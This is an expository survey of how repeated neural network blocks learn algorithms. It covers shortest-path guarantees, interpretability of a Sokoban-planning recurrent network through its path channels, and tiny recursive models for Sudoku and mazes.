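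The number of training rounds can determine which procedure a network learns. In another experiment, Mohsenvand trained the cold block to decide whether a set of constraints, each linking two yes-or-no variables, had a solution. An impossible set contains a chain of implications that ends in a contradiction. When training allowed few more rounds than necessary, the network learned to join chains together, and it needed about one more round each time the chain doubled in length. After training on at most 16 variables, two of the three copies were right on every test problem with 500 variables, and the third made one error. An earlier run with more rounds than necessary and a higher learning rate produced a rule that stopped working at chains of 24 to 31 steps. The prefix-sum and looped-transformer experiments also suggested that networks learn to work about as fast as training requires.

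### When a few small graphs fix the rule

These tests cannot show that a network is right on every graph, but Nerem and colleagues prove a result of this kind for shortest paths. It applies to networks that take a minimum over messages and whose learned functions use the ReLU, a common non-linear step that replaces negative numbers with zero. *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) cites evidence that ReLU networks tend to continue in straight lines outside their training range. Addition is linear, so a message function that adds small numbers correctly has a good chance of adding large ones correctly.

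A stripped-down case shows how a few examples can fix the rule. Ignoring the ReLU, the simplest such network computes

$$h_v = \min_{u} \left( p\, d_u + q\, w_{uv} \right) + r,$$

with three unknown numbers $p$, $q$ and $r$. Bellman–Ford has $p = q = 1$ and $r = 0$. Suppose the first training graphs are single edges of different weights $a$, with the source at one end. The far node's correct distance is $a$, so $qa + r = a$ for every $a$, which forces $q = 1$ and $r = 0$. Then suppose a node at distance $a$ from the source has a further neighbour across an edge of weight 0. That neighbour's correct distance is also $a$, so $pa = a$ and $p = 1$. No other values fit these examples, and the resulting rule is right on graphs of any size.

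The ReLU complicates this because it can set parts of the function to zero. Nerem and colleagues show that eight paths of one or two edges are still enough for a one-layer network. If the network's error on these paths is below $\epsilon/20$, its error on one Bellman–Ford step in any graph is at most $\epsilon$ times the correct value, plus $\epsilon$.

Larger networks have many spare parameters, which could fit the small graphs in some other way. The main theorem excludes this by charging for every parameter that isn't zero. The loss is

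$$\text{average error} + \eta \times (\text{number of non-zero parameters}).$$

Suppose the network has $L$ layers, its learned functions have $m$ layers each, and it must perform $K \leq L$ steps of Bellman–Ford. The algorithm then needs $mL + mK + K$ non-zero parameters, or 10 when $L$, $m$ and $K$ are all 2. The proof shows that no network with fewer can fit a certain small set of training graphs. A network close to the lowest possible loss therefore has exactly this many non-zero parameters, and their arrangement forces the network to implement Bellman–Ford.

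In full, let the training set include those graphs and have $R$ nodes that the source can reach. If the loss is within $\epsilon$ of its minimum, and

$$0 < \epsilon < \eta < \frac{1}{2R\,(mL + mK + K)},$$

then every distance the network computes is within a factor of $1 \pm R\epsilon$ of the correct $K$-step distance. This holds on any graph with non-negative weights, provided their sum is smaller than the number that stands for infinity.

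The theorem does not guarantee that training will get that close to the minimum. Gradient descent cannot directly minimize a count of parameters, so Nerem and colleagues penalized the parameters' absolute values instead and trained a two-layer network on two steps of Bellman–Ford. The network's parameters approached the predicted form. The table gives the average relative error on random graphs for one pass (two steps) and three consecutive passes (six steps).

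| Nodes | One pass, no penalty | One pass, penalty | Three passes, no penalty | Three passes, penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.0% | 0.36% | 6.2% | 0.22% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 0.36% | 8.8% | 0.29% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.35% | 9.5% | 0.41% |

Graph size made almost no difference to either network in a single pass. Over repeated passes, errors grew severalfold in the network without the penalty but hardly at all in the one with it.

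The guarantee is stronger for large graphs than for long routes because it covers only a single pass of $K$ steps. Errors can multiply when the network runs again on its own output. If every pass overestimated distances by 0.36%, 100 passes could make them 43% too long. Errors did not build up this way over three passes, but a road map 63 edges deep would need 32 passes of this network.

### Given steps and found procedures

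A network trained to copy Bellman–Ford shows that a repeated local block can represent the rule, and the experiments measure how accurately it does so. They do not show that training would produce the rule without this supervision, because the loss rewards matching the algorithm's distances in each round. DT-Net's training, by contrast, did not explicitly identify dead ends. The guarantee by Nerem and colleagues is closer to copying than to discovery, because their network has the minimum operation built in and its training labels are the distances after two steps, not the finished shortest paths.

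However, final answers provide more information about the intermediate steps in some tasks than in others. In the five-node graph, the final label for D identifies C as its predecessor, and the labels for C and A give the rest of the route. The full set of answers thus contains the solution to every subproblem and lacks only the order in which to compute them. Prefix sums are similar, since every output bit is the answer for a shorter string. Maze labels provide less information because they mark the path but not the depth of each side branch. NeuralSolver had even less information when it was trained on the first move alone.

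By this measure, the clearest discoveries are the cold block's depth-first search and its chains of implications, which it learned without any intermediate values. The designer still supplied states for pairs and a way to compare counts exactly. The general network on the 250-town map received less help and learned a rule that failed beyond 26 roads. Training on answers alone can produce a general procedure, but so far it has done so less reliably than training on a record of the steps combined with discrete states.

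The distinction matters for the worry about mesa-optimizers, which concerns procedures that training produces without anyone asking for them. A network trained to copy a chosen algorithm provides little evidence about which procedures those would be. It is more useful for checking methods of analysis, since researchers know which rule it should contain. Results so far suggest caution in assuming that it does. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* examined the benchmark's standard insertion-sort network and found evidence that a network can produce correct final results without faithfully executing the algorithm. Yu and colleagues found that FloydNet's layers tracked the textbook's intermediate results on the largest-sum task, but declined to conclude that the network was executing the textbook algorithm.

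## Sokoban: plans extended square by square

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner can never leave it. A push that looks helpful may make the level unsolvable many moves later, so the game is a common test of planning. Solving Sokoban is PSPACE-complete in general, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the puzzle.

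The Sokoban network learned from reward alone, whereas the maze and chess networks learned from solutions, and networks in many of the graph experiments learned from the steps of an algorithm. Any procedure the Sokoban network has for solving levels therefore developed during training without a demonstration.

### Three layers, three times per move

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a general network with no built-in planner could behave like one that plans. Their design was the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Later researchers studied the internals of one version, DRC(3,3), which has three convolutional LSTM layers and runs the whole stack three times before each move. Each run through the stack is one iteration.

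Each layer has 32 channels and a 3×3 window, and receives the picture of the board at every iteration. The state carries over from one move to the next, so the network runs for 90 iterations on a level that takes 30 moves. Information can travel nine squares per move through the windows. But the layers also receive the average and the maximum of each channel over the whole board, so the rule is not strictly local. A fully connected part at the end turns the state into a move.

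Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a DRC(3,3) with 1.29 million parameters for two billion moves. Each of the 900,000 training levels had four boxes and four targets in an 8×8 playing area. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every move.

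### Thinking time and pacing

If each iteration improves a plan, extra iterations before the first move should help. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues showed the network the opening board several times and ignored the moves it chose. Six of these "thinking steps", or 18 extra iterations, raised the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by 4.7 percentage points. The share fell slightly beyond 16 steps.

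*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for three sets of levels, along with those of a feed-forward network with more than twice as many parameters.

| Levels | DRC(3,3) | DRC(3,3), six thinking steps | Feed-forward network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 99.3% | 99.7% | 97.9% |
| Medium | 76.6% | 81.3% | 59.4% |
| Hard | 42.8% | 49.7% | 26.2% |

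The medium and hard sets consist of levels that earlier DRC networks failed to solve, so their difficulty, like a chess rating, is based on failure rather than the number of steps a solution needs. But the levels that the network solved only after more thinking also took more moves to solve, even by the shortest route. On levels that the network could solve only with six thinking steps, it put its first box on a target about four moves too early when it didn't have them. With the extra thinking, the network solved 6.9% of levels that it had failed before, but failed 2.2% that it had solved.

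The network also gains thinking time on its own by walking in circles. On some levels the agent returns to its starting square without touching a box, although each move lowers its score by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, most of them beginning in the first five moves. When the network was about to start a cycle of $N$ moves, they gave it $N$ thinking steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, it then made the same moves as it had originally made after the cycle, for at least 30 moves. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that 82% of cycles disappeared when the network was given thinking steps first.

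In another experiment, the researchers trained versions of the network that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often these versions stood still instead of walking, but their total time in cycles stayed about the same. Most of the pacing therefore seems to serve to gain iterations, though some cycles may be accidental.

### Reading future pushes from single squares

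Better play with more time shows that the iterations are useful, but not what they do. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a DRC(3,3) that they had trained themselves. They count an agent as planning if it meets three conditions:

1. It forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
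3. The plans influence what it does.

To look for plans, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a chosen fact from a network's state. For every square, one probe had to predict in which direction the agent would next push a box off that square, with "never" as a fifth possible answer. The probe sees only the 32 numbers $g$ that a layer stores at that square. It gives each answer $k$ the score

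$$s_k = w_k \cdot g$$

and picks the highest. With 160 parameters, it is too small to solve the level itself. A second probe predicted from which side the agent would next step onto the square.

Both probes did far better than similar probes given the board directly, and adding the neighbouring squares to their input made little difference. The network evidently stores its future pushes at the squares where they will happen. The predictions, drawn as arrows, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, with an occasional arrow missing or wrong. They became more accurate over the 15 extra iterations that five thinking steps provide.

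For the third condition, Bush and colleagues changed the state and watched the agent's behaviour. They built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short one. They then added the probe's vector for "never" along the short route, and the vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. Doing this in the last layer made the agent solve the level by the long route in 98.8% of the path levels and 80.6% of the box levels. Random vectors of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1%. Changing the box plan in the first layer worked only 56.2% of the time.

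The evidence for the second condition, evaluation, is much weaker. It consists mainly of pictures of plans changing in hand-made levels. In one level, the plan first takes a box through a corridor, although the agent could never get behind the box to push it all the way. A few iterations later, the plan shows a longer route. The pictures show that a better plan replaced a bad one, but a rule that only erases blocked routes might produce the same sequence. When Bush and colleagues removed a wall during play to open a shorter route, the plan switched to that route in three of their five examples but not in the other two.

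They also tested the network on levels where the obvious first push blocks the entrance to a corridor that has another box at its far end. For corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, the agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 thinking steps to solve at least half the levels. It needed one more step for every four squares, as expected if the path grows back from the far end at a steady speed. Like the straight line in the prefix-sum experiments, this supports a local process but doesn't show what that process is.

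Even if a network stores a plan, repetition may not have built it. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a probe could read future pushes about as well from their feed-forward network as from the DRC. They had to examine the DRC's weights to find out how it builds its plans.

### Path channels

The work that Taufeeque and colleagues published in 2025, and presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, made the probes unnecessary. The three layers have 96 channels between them, and many of these stand for one direction of movement. If a "box right" channel has a high value at some square, the agent will push a box to the right when one stands there. They inspected every channel by hand and sorted them into two groups:

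- 59 *path channels*, of which 20 store box movements, 10 store the agent's movements and 29 combine several directions;
- 37 others, of which 8 mostly mark targets, 8 carry the next move and 21 have no clear meaning.

Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover 10 to 50 moves ahead. This lets two boxes cross the same square in different directions at different times. The second push stays in a long-term channel until the first is over, then moves into a short-term one.

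To test the sorting, they erased the memory of selected channels by setting each one's previous value to zero at every move and letting the network recompute it from the board and the other channels. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%. The path channels therefore hold most of the information that has to last from move to move, though the other channels also contribute.

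They then edited the channels to make the agent choose a different move. Editing the box and agent channels together succeeded 88.1% of the time. Editing only the box channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, slightly above the 2024 probe's best result of 82.5%. Editing only the agent channels succeeded 53.2% of the time, partly because the test included moves where the agent was pushing a box, and the agent channels matter only when it is not.

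### How a path grows

Once each channel has a direction, the weights between channels become readable. Suppose there is just one box channel per direction, and let $R_x$ be the value of the "right" channel at square $x$. In simplified form, each update feeds it the sum

$$a R_{x-1} + b R_{x+1} + t_x - c\,(L_x + U_x + D_x) + e_x.$$

The positive weights $a$ and $b$ extend a path forward and backward. The term $t_x$ adds the contribution of paths that turn at this square, and $e_x$ adds that of the board. $L_x$, $U_x$ and $D_x$ are the values for left, up and down at the same square, and they compete with $R_x$. The real network has several channels per direction and passes the sums through gates. Many kernels match this pattern only roughly.

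In a straight corridor with a box on square 1 and a target on square 7, the box has to move right from each of squares 1 to 6. The board's contribution turns "right" on at squares 1 and 6, and the weights $a$ and $b$ turn it on at squares 2 to 5.

| Update | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | on | | | | | on |
| 1 | on | on | | | on | on |
| 2 | on | on | on | on | on | on |

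On their own, $a$ and $b$ would not stop the path there. The next update would extend it onto the target and to the square behind the box. Negative contributions at those squares, from the board picture and from the channels that mark targets, cancel this extension. Walls produce negative values in the same way. Where a path cannot continue straight, the turning weights start it in another direction. These weights are smaller than the straight ones, so paths tend to turn only when they must.

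To turn a box path into a move, further weights copy the path into the agent channels, shifted by one square to where the agent must stand to push. The agent channels also extend a path from the agent to the box. Separate channels then pick out the step at the agent's current square and spread it over the whole board, where the final layers read it. After the move, the new picture of the board erases the step just taken.

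### Pruning and competition

The weights that extend a path can also remove it. If square 4 of the corridor turns out to be a wall, $R_4$ becomes negative. The term $bR_4$ then lowers $R_3$, which lowers $R_2$, while $a$ carries the negative value to squares 5 and 6, so the blocked path fades from the wall outwards.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed this in a 20×20 level. A path growing back from the target reached a junction and continued straight, because the weights for continuing straight are stronger than those for turning. It later turned and ran into a wall. The negative value at the wall spread back to the junction and weakened the straight branch, so the other branch could grow until it met the path coming from the box. When they forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network drew its path straight through the wall.

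They repeated this intervention on 512 levels, at moments when a path value next to a negative one had just dropped by more than half. Making the negative value positive prevented the drop in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to negative values that have other causes, such as competition between directions, which occurs only in the short-term channels.

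This resembles dead-end filling in mazes, except that the Sokoban network proposes particular routes and removes only those that fail.

When no route is blocked, competition between directions determines which one the network chooses. Each direction at a square suppresses the others through the weight $c$, so a small lead grows until only one direction remains. In one level, going down then right was as good as going right then down. Both routes appeared in the first iterations, and one soon vanished. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes remained.

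Path channels and extension weights also appeared in four more networks trained from different random starts, and the competition pattern appeared in most of them. This training and architecture therefore produce the mechanism regularly. It is unknown whether other architectures learn it.

### Boards larger than those in training

The network struggles on large boards because of the same weights. Its final layers accept only 10×10 pictures, so in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced them with a small readout that works at any size. The network then solved 64 of 484 published levels that were larger than 10×10 in both dimensions. On test levels with long zig-zag corridors, it solved boards up to 15×15 but failed at 16×16 and above, however many thinking steps it had.

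The later analysis found that path values fade with distance and disappear after 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore multiplied the recurrent weights, which include the extension kernels, by a constant. Without retraining, the network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25 and a 40×40 version of the level with the blocked branch. They give the factor as 1.4 in the main text, but in the appendix they report solving the level with a factor of 1.2 and show a run at 1.4 in which the plan got stuck in a loop and the other values changed chaotically.

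As a hypothetical example, if a path kept 85% of its strength from one square to the next, about 9% would remain after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.2 would raise the 85% to 102%, enough to sustain a path of any length. Multiplying by 1.4 would raise it to 119%, and a wrong path may then become too strong for a negative value to erase. Bear and colleagues faced a similar trade-off when they chose how strongly their block should shrink differences. The success of such a simple edit is good evidence that the researchers have found the weights that carry the plan.

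### What decides between two plans

The path channels do not appear to store the kind of values that a Bellman update computes. The network loses 0.1 points with every move, yet Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that longer paths have lower values.

One experiment tested which route the network prefers on a level with a route of 13 squares and another of 7. The starting state already contained each route except for its last two squares. The network completed both and kept the longer one, which had reached the target with a stronger value. When the long route lacked three squares and the short one two, the network kept the short one. In normal play both routes start from nothing, so the shorter one usually connects first. At least on this one level, that timing explains the preference for short routes.

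Taufeeque and colleagues still liken the path values to a value function, because targets send positive values along a path, obstacles send negative ones, and competition then compares them. In their talk slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call this "sort of a value function" and count the network as an example of a mesa-optimizer.

In 2024, by contrast, the same group had concluded with low confidence that the network does not search. Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. A probe could read the network's estimate of its total future reward almost perfectly, but probably by counting the squares on the planned path. They found no separate values for rival plans. The number of thinking steps a level needed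 was also only weakly related to the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm.

The 2025 results fill part of this gap. Rival routes exist side by side, and a mechanism selects one by comparing the strength of different directions at a single square. That strength depends on how early and how directly a path connected. The mechanism rejects blocked routes, which is a basic kind of evaluation, but no part of it found so far predicts what the board will look like after a plan has been carried out.

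### How far "bidirectional search" fits

Bush and colleagues saw "a strong resemblance to parallelized bidirectional search" in their pictures. Later analysis of the weights confirmed much of this resemblance, since separate kernels extend paths forward from boxes and backward from targets, and many paths grow at once. The description is fair for how the network plans a single box's route.

The comparison with bidirectional search fits the whole puzzle less well. A textbook bidirectional search works with complete positions, which in Sokoban means the places of the player and all the boxes. It searches forward from the opening position and backward from solved ones until the two searches meet in the same position. The network's paths instead run over a map of squares. None of these studies found that the network stored a position in which some boxes had already moved, although much of Sokoban's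 difficulty comes from boxes getting in each other's way.

The network may handle some of these conflicts without one. In the blocked-corridor levels, the plan changed when the agent's path, extending backward from the far end, reached the square that the first push was about to block. Two plans then included the same square, which a local rule can detect. Bush and colleagues suspect that a step like this happens in or just after the second layer, because adding the agent's future path to the state there was enough to prevent the bad push.

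Other conflicts have no such explanation yet. Two boxes can head for the same target from different sides without sharing a square on the way. In several of Bush and colleagues' examples, the network first planned this and then sent one box elsewhere, but competition between directions at one square does not explain the change. Sometimes the network does not make this change. Taufeeque and colleagues show a level in which the agent puts one box on a target, replaces it with another, and keeps swapping the two indefinitely.

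Taufeeque and colleagues cannot explain two more behaviours. The agent sometimes leaves one box to push another and then returns, which saves walking, but they do not know how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also make it choose a different plan for reasons unrelated to which plan is better.

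## Sudoku and hard mazes: small recursive reasoning models

Most of the networks described so far are built to pass information mainly between neighbours. In 2025, researchers began training small networks that keep the repeated block but drop this restriction. The first, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) by Guan Wang and colleagues, has 27 million parameters. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified it into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 5 to 7 million. Both learn from about 1,000 puzzles and their solutions, along with many reshuffled copies.

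### A working state and an answer state

HRM carries two states, each with 512 numbers for every cell of the grid. The fast state $z_L$ serves as working memory. The slow state $z_H$ holds the current answer, which a readout turns into digits or path marks. Each state has its own network of four transformer layers. HRM works in segments, and each segment has three steps:

1. Update the fast state twice, using both states and the puzzle.
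2. Update the slow state once, using both states.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2.

After every segment, training compares the answer with the full solution and adjusts the parameters. The next segment starts from the last one's final states, but gradients don't pass back across the boundary. Each puzzle gets at most 16 segments. This method, called deep supervision, closely resembles the progressive loss, which also trains a block to improve partly finished work. But deep supervision computes a loss after every segment instead of stopping at random points, so the parameters change while a puzzle is still in progress.

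Another output estimates whether the current answer is right. During training, a new puzzle replaces one that seems finished, which for Sudoku happens after fewer than two segments on average. At test time, HRM runs all 16 segments.

HRM's gradients pass through only the last two of the six updates in a segment. Its designers justified this by assuming that the states had reached a fixed point, but Jolicoeur-Martineau found that they were still changing. TRM does not need the assumption. It uses one network $f$ with two layers to update both a working state $z$ and an answer $y$:

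$$z \leftarrow f(x + y + z) \ \text{ six times}, \qquad y \leftarrow f(y + z) \ \text{ once}.$$

Only the first update includes the puzzle $x$, which lets a single network do both jobs. Each segment runs this cycle three times and backpropagates through all of the last cycle. TRM solved 87.4% of hard Sudoku puzzles with this longer gradient path and 56.5% with HRM's shorter one.

TRM's accuracy fell to 71.9% when it carried only one state. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) later made a single state work in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*. Each number in that state is a running average of the network's outputs. Some averages change quickly and others slowly, and the readout uses only the slow half. This version beat their own TRM by 3.8 points at the same size. Two separate states are therefore unnecessary, although reading the answer from slowly changing values does seem to help.

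Repetition matters far more. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) reports that a network of 42 blocks, each with its own weights, solved 94% of its training Sudokus but only 2.6% of new ones. A network that repeated two blocks 21 times solved 32.6% of new ones. Running 16 segments and updating the parameters after each raised this to 74.7%, and adding the second state and learned stopping raised it to 84.8%.

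### Any cell can draw on any other

The transformer layers in HRM use attention, so each cell can use information from every other cell in a single layer. The distance bound for the convolutional networks therefore does not apply to HRM, and nothing in the design requires the learned rule to be local.

This is reasonable for Sudoku because a digit rules out the same digit anywhere in its row, column and box. TRM's best Sudoku version goes further and replaces attention with fixed weights between every pair of grid positions. It beats the version with attention by almost 13 points, but its weights fit only an 81-cell grid. The same design solved none of the 30×30 mazes.

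In mazes, global access lets a model find much of the solution very early. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that HRM's maze answers largely settle after the first recurrent update. The routes are more than 110 steps long, so a rule that extended a route by one square per layer from both ends would need about 55 layers. A whole segment has only 24, so HRM evidently does not trace the route square by square.

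### The scores, and loops in the mazes

The usual Sudoku test, Sudoku-Extreme, has about 423,000 very hard puzzles. The usual maze test, Maze-Hard, has 1,000 mazes on 30×30 grids. An answer counts as correct only if every cell matches the label.

Most Maze-Hard mazes contain loops. Huang and colleagues report that most have more than one shortest path, and two different routes between the same squares always form a loop. Dead-end filling would therefore fail on most of this set, so the networks that do well must have learned something else.

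The loops also make the scores hard to interpret. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Maze-Hard maze can have between ten thousand and ten billion equally short paths, yet the label shows only one. If the labels had been chosen at random, even a perfect solver would rarely match them. TRM matches 85.3%, so the choice must follow some pattern that a network can learn. Glass and colleagues report that the training labels are inconsistent and that TRM reaches 94.5% with corrected ones. Part of TRM's apparent failure to find short paths therefore came from not being able to predict which path the label would show.

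Spitznagel and Keuper (2026) avoid this problem in *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata* by checking the path itself. They trained a cellular automaton on the same mazes, letting each cell learn which positions to read from. On newly generated mazes of the same size, all its paths were valid and 99.4% were as short as possible.

Huang and colleagues instead built a new set, Maze-Unique, from perfect mazes of the same size with routes of similar length. Dead-end filling solves all of them, but HRM solved 0.3% and TRM 44.9%. DT-Net had no difficulty with perfect mazes of this size after training on 50,000 9×9 mazes, whereas HRM and TRM had 1,000 training mazes.

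The table compares the two original models with some of the best results of 2026. Attractor Models come from *Solve the Loop* (2026), which trains the loop to reach a fixed point. The results in the last two rows come from many runs per puzzle.

| Network | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | Maze-Unique |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 0.3% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.9% |
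| TRM with fixed weights | 5 million (Sudoku) | 87.4% | 0% | – |
| Attractor Models | 27 million | 91.4% | 93.1% | – |
| Equilibrium Reasoner, 128 runs | 5 million (Sudoku) | 99.8% | – | 93.0% |
| Tiny Recursive Message Passing, 64 runs | 33,000 (Sudoku), 61,000 (mazes) | 99.9% | – | 100% |

Salvatori and colleagues tested on only 1,000 of the Sudoku puzzles. Glass and colleagues also list a denoising network that scores 99.90% on Sudoku-Extreme, so the benchmark can do little to distinguish the best methods.

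### Putting the neighbours back

Salvatori and colleagues combined deep supervision with message passing, treating each cell of the puzzle as a node. On Maze-Unique, networks with 9,000 to 128,000 parameters solved an average of 98.9% to 99.9% of the test mazes, and the smaller networks did almost as well as the larger ones. These averages exclude training runs that did badly on validation mazes, and the networks had up to 64 parallel attempts at each maze.

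A version with 61,000 parameters also solved 99.9% in a single run without guessing. It was ready to stop after about 200 rounds of messages on average. Routes in this set have 100 to 140 squares, so 200 rounds are enough for information to travel the whole route one square at a time.

However, the exchange is not purely local. The main text describes links between connected open squares, but in the appendix each cell has seven neighbours, which are the four adjacent squares and one extra node each for its row, its column and the whole grid. Two distant cells can therefore affect each other within two rounds. The extra nodes average over 30 or 900 cells, so they probably carry summaries more than the details of a route, but nobody has tested this by removing them.

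In the same paper, Salvatori and colleagues tested the effect of restricting connections more directly. A transformer with about 32,000 parameters solved 18.6% of the Maze-Unique mazes when each cell could attend to all the others, and 99.4% when each cell could attend only to its neighbours in the graph. On Sudoku, the same change raised accuracy only from 96.9% to 98.1%. With so few parameters and only 1,000 training mazes, being able to attend to every cell is apparently a handicap, because the network has to learn which cells are connected.

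### What probes and interventions found in HRM

Rodrigues and Kang examined the released HRM models by changing their states during a run. On Sudoku, the slow state holds the developing solution. Freezing it after the first segment cut the share of correct cells by 9.1 points, while freezing the fast state made almost no difference. When they replaced the slow state with one from another puzzle, the output shifted towards that puzzle's digits and even overwrote some of the original puzzle's given digits.

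On mazes the roles partly reverse. When a fast state from another maze was inserted from the fifth segment onwards, the share of valid paths fell by 43 to 56 percentage points. A slow state from another maze did little harm until the final readout. The fast state therefore carries the path while the network is working, and the slow state matters mostly for the output. The same architecture can divide the work differently for different tasks, so the names "high-level" and "low-level" do not show what a state does.

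Rodrigues and Kang also trained linear probes on the slow state, like those used on the Sokoban network. One probe classified whether a Sudoku cell broke a row, column or box rule with about 88% accuracy, and another classified whether a maze answer contained a valid path with 96% accuracy. But removing the probes' directions changed performance no more than removing random ones. There is therefore no sign that HRM uses this information in the form the probes read, unlike in Sokoban, where adding a probe's direction redirected the agent.

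This is a weak negative result, because a network may store the same information in several ways, and removing one direction leaves the rest. A finer breakdown of the state into thousands of features also gave a negative result, since removing the 50 most active features did no more damage than removing 50 random ones. The computation seems to be spread widely across the state, unlike in the Sokoban network, where researchers could pick out channels by hand.

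### How local the influence is

Attention permits distant influence, but a trained network need not use it. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, measured how far influence spreads in HRM and TRM. They add noise to the state at one cell $v$ and record how much the state later changes at every cell $u$, written $A[u,v]$. The locality score is the share of the total change that falls in a neighbourhood $N(v)$:

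$$L(v) = \frac{\sum_{u \in N(v)} A[u,v]}{\sum_{u} A[u,v]}.$$

The definition of the neighbourhood differs for each task. In the third task, ARC-AGI, the solver must use examples to infer the rule for transforming coloured grids. The table gives the scores for changes within the slow state (the answer state in TRM) and the score expected if influence did not depend on distance.

| Task | Neighbourhood | Expected | HRM | TRM |
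| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze-Hard | Up to one step along the path | 2.6% | 37.3% | 58.0% |
| Sudoku-Extreme | Same 3×3 box | 11.1% | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| ARC-AGI | Same coloured object | 38.4% (HRM), 31.4% (TRM) | 61.9% | 75.4% |

Influence is more local than chance in every case, most clearly in mazes, but still far from the strict locality of a convolution. In TRM's maze network, the score drops to 3.9% when the researchers measure the effect one cycle later. By then the disturbance has spread almost evenly over the whole path. Changes within TRM's working state are even more diffuse, at 3.2%.

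The scores overstate influence between different cells, because the neighbourhood includes the disturbed cell itself. The expected 2.6% matches three squares out of a path of about 114. A cell that only kept its own noise would score 100% without affecting any neighbour. The Sudoku scores can also understate local influence, because effects along a row or column follow the puzzle's rules as closely as effects within a box, but count as distant if they land outside the box. The scores therefore can't show that one task makes the learned rule more local than another.

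### Moving towards attractors

If a network doesn't trace a route or fill in cells in a fixed order, tracking how its state changes may be a better way to understand what it does. Huang and colleagues describe reasoning as movement towards an attractor, a state or small set of states that draws in nearby states as the block repeats. A network is useful if its attractors correspond to correct answers and its runs usually reach them. This extends the idea of path independence, since a puzzle may have several attractors and only some may be correct.

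Recursive reasoning models can have attractors that are wrong answers. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM sometimes settles on a wrong Sudoku grid. Such states are local minima of the number of broken rules, and HRM stays in them because any small change would break more rules. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) gives computer-assisted proofs for 51 selected cases from smaller networks that solve 4×4 Sudoku. The proofs establish that an incorrect attracting fixed point exists and that a gradual change to the input removes it.

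Ren and Liu describe HRM's behaviour as guessing. Averaged over many puzzles, the error falls smoothly across segments, but on a single hard puzzle it typically stays level for many segments and then drops abruptly to zero. HRM also failed on some puzzles with only one blank cell, and on very easy puzzles it kept a correct answer only about 75% of the time. Its training set contained only hard puzzles, so it was rarely trained to leave a nearly complete grid unchanged. Adding easier copies of the training puzzles fixed this and raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%.

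The wrong resting points are better evidence of guessing than the sudden drop, because a solver that filled in only digits it had proved would never settle on a wrong grid. An orderly solver could also produce a sudden drop. Deductions in Sudoku depend on one another, so it could make little visible progress and then finish quickly once it found a key digit.

Huang and colleagues changed training to make correct attractors easier to reach. Their Equilibrium Reasoner starts each run from a random state and adds a little noise at every update. These two changes raised TRM's accuracy from 44.9% to 82.2% on Maze-Unique, but only from 84.8% to 86.4% on Sudoku. Running for four times as many segments then raised accuracy to 88.9% on Maze-Unique and 93.0% on Sudoku.

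### Restarts and selection

A run caught by a wrong attractor may stay there however long it continues, but a new run from another starting state may avoid it. If each run independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $B$ runs succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^B.$$

If each run independently solves a puzzle with probability $p = 0.01$, the chance that at least one of 128 runs solves it is 72%. Restarts can therefore help with puzzles that the network almost always gets wrong, provided that there is a way to pick the right answer from the 128.

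Huang and colleagues pick the run whose state is changing least at the end. With 128 runs, this raised accuracy to 99.8% on Sudoku and 93.0% on Maze-Unique. The rule works only if settled states are usually correct. In the original TRM, which often settles on wrong answers, it could do worse than a majority vote. Salvatori and colleagues instead use the network's estimate of whether its answer is right. On Sudoku, selecting by this estimate gave a correct answer essentially whenever one of the 64 runs had produced one.

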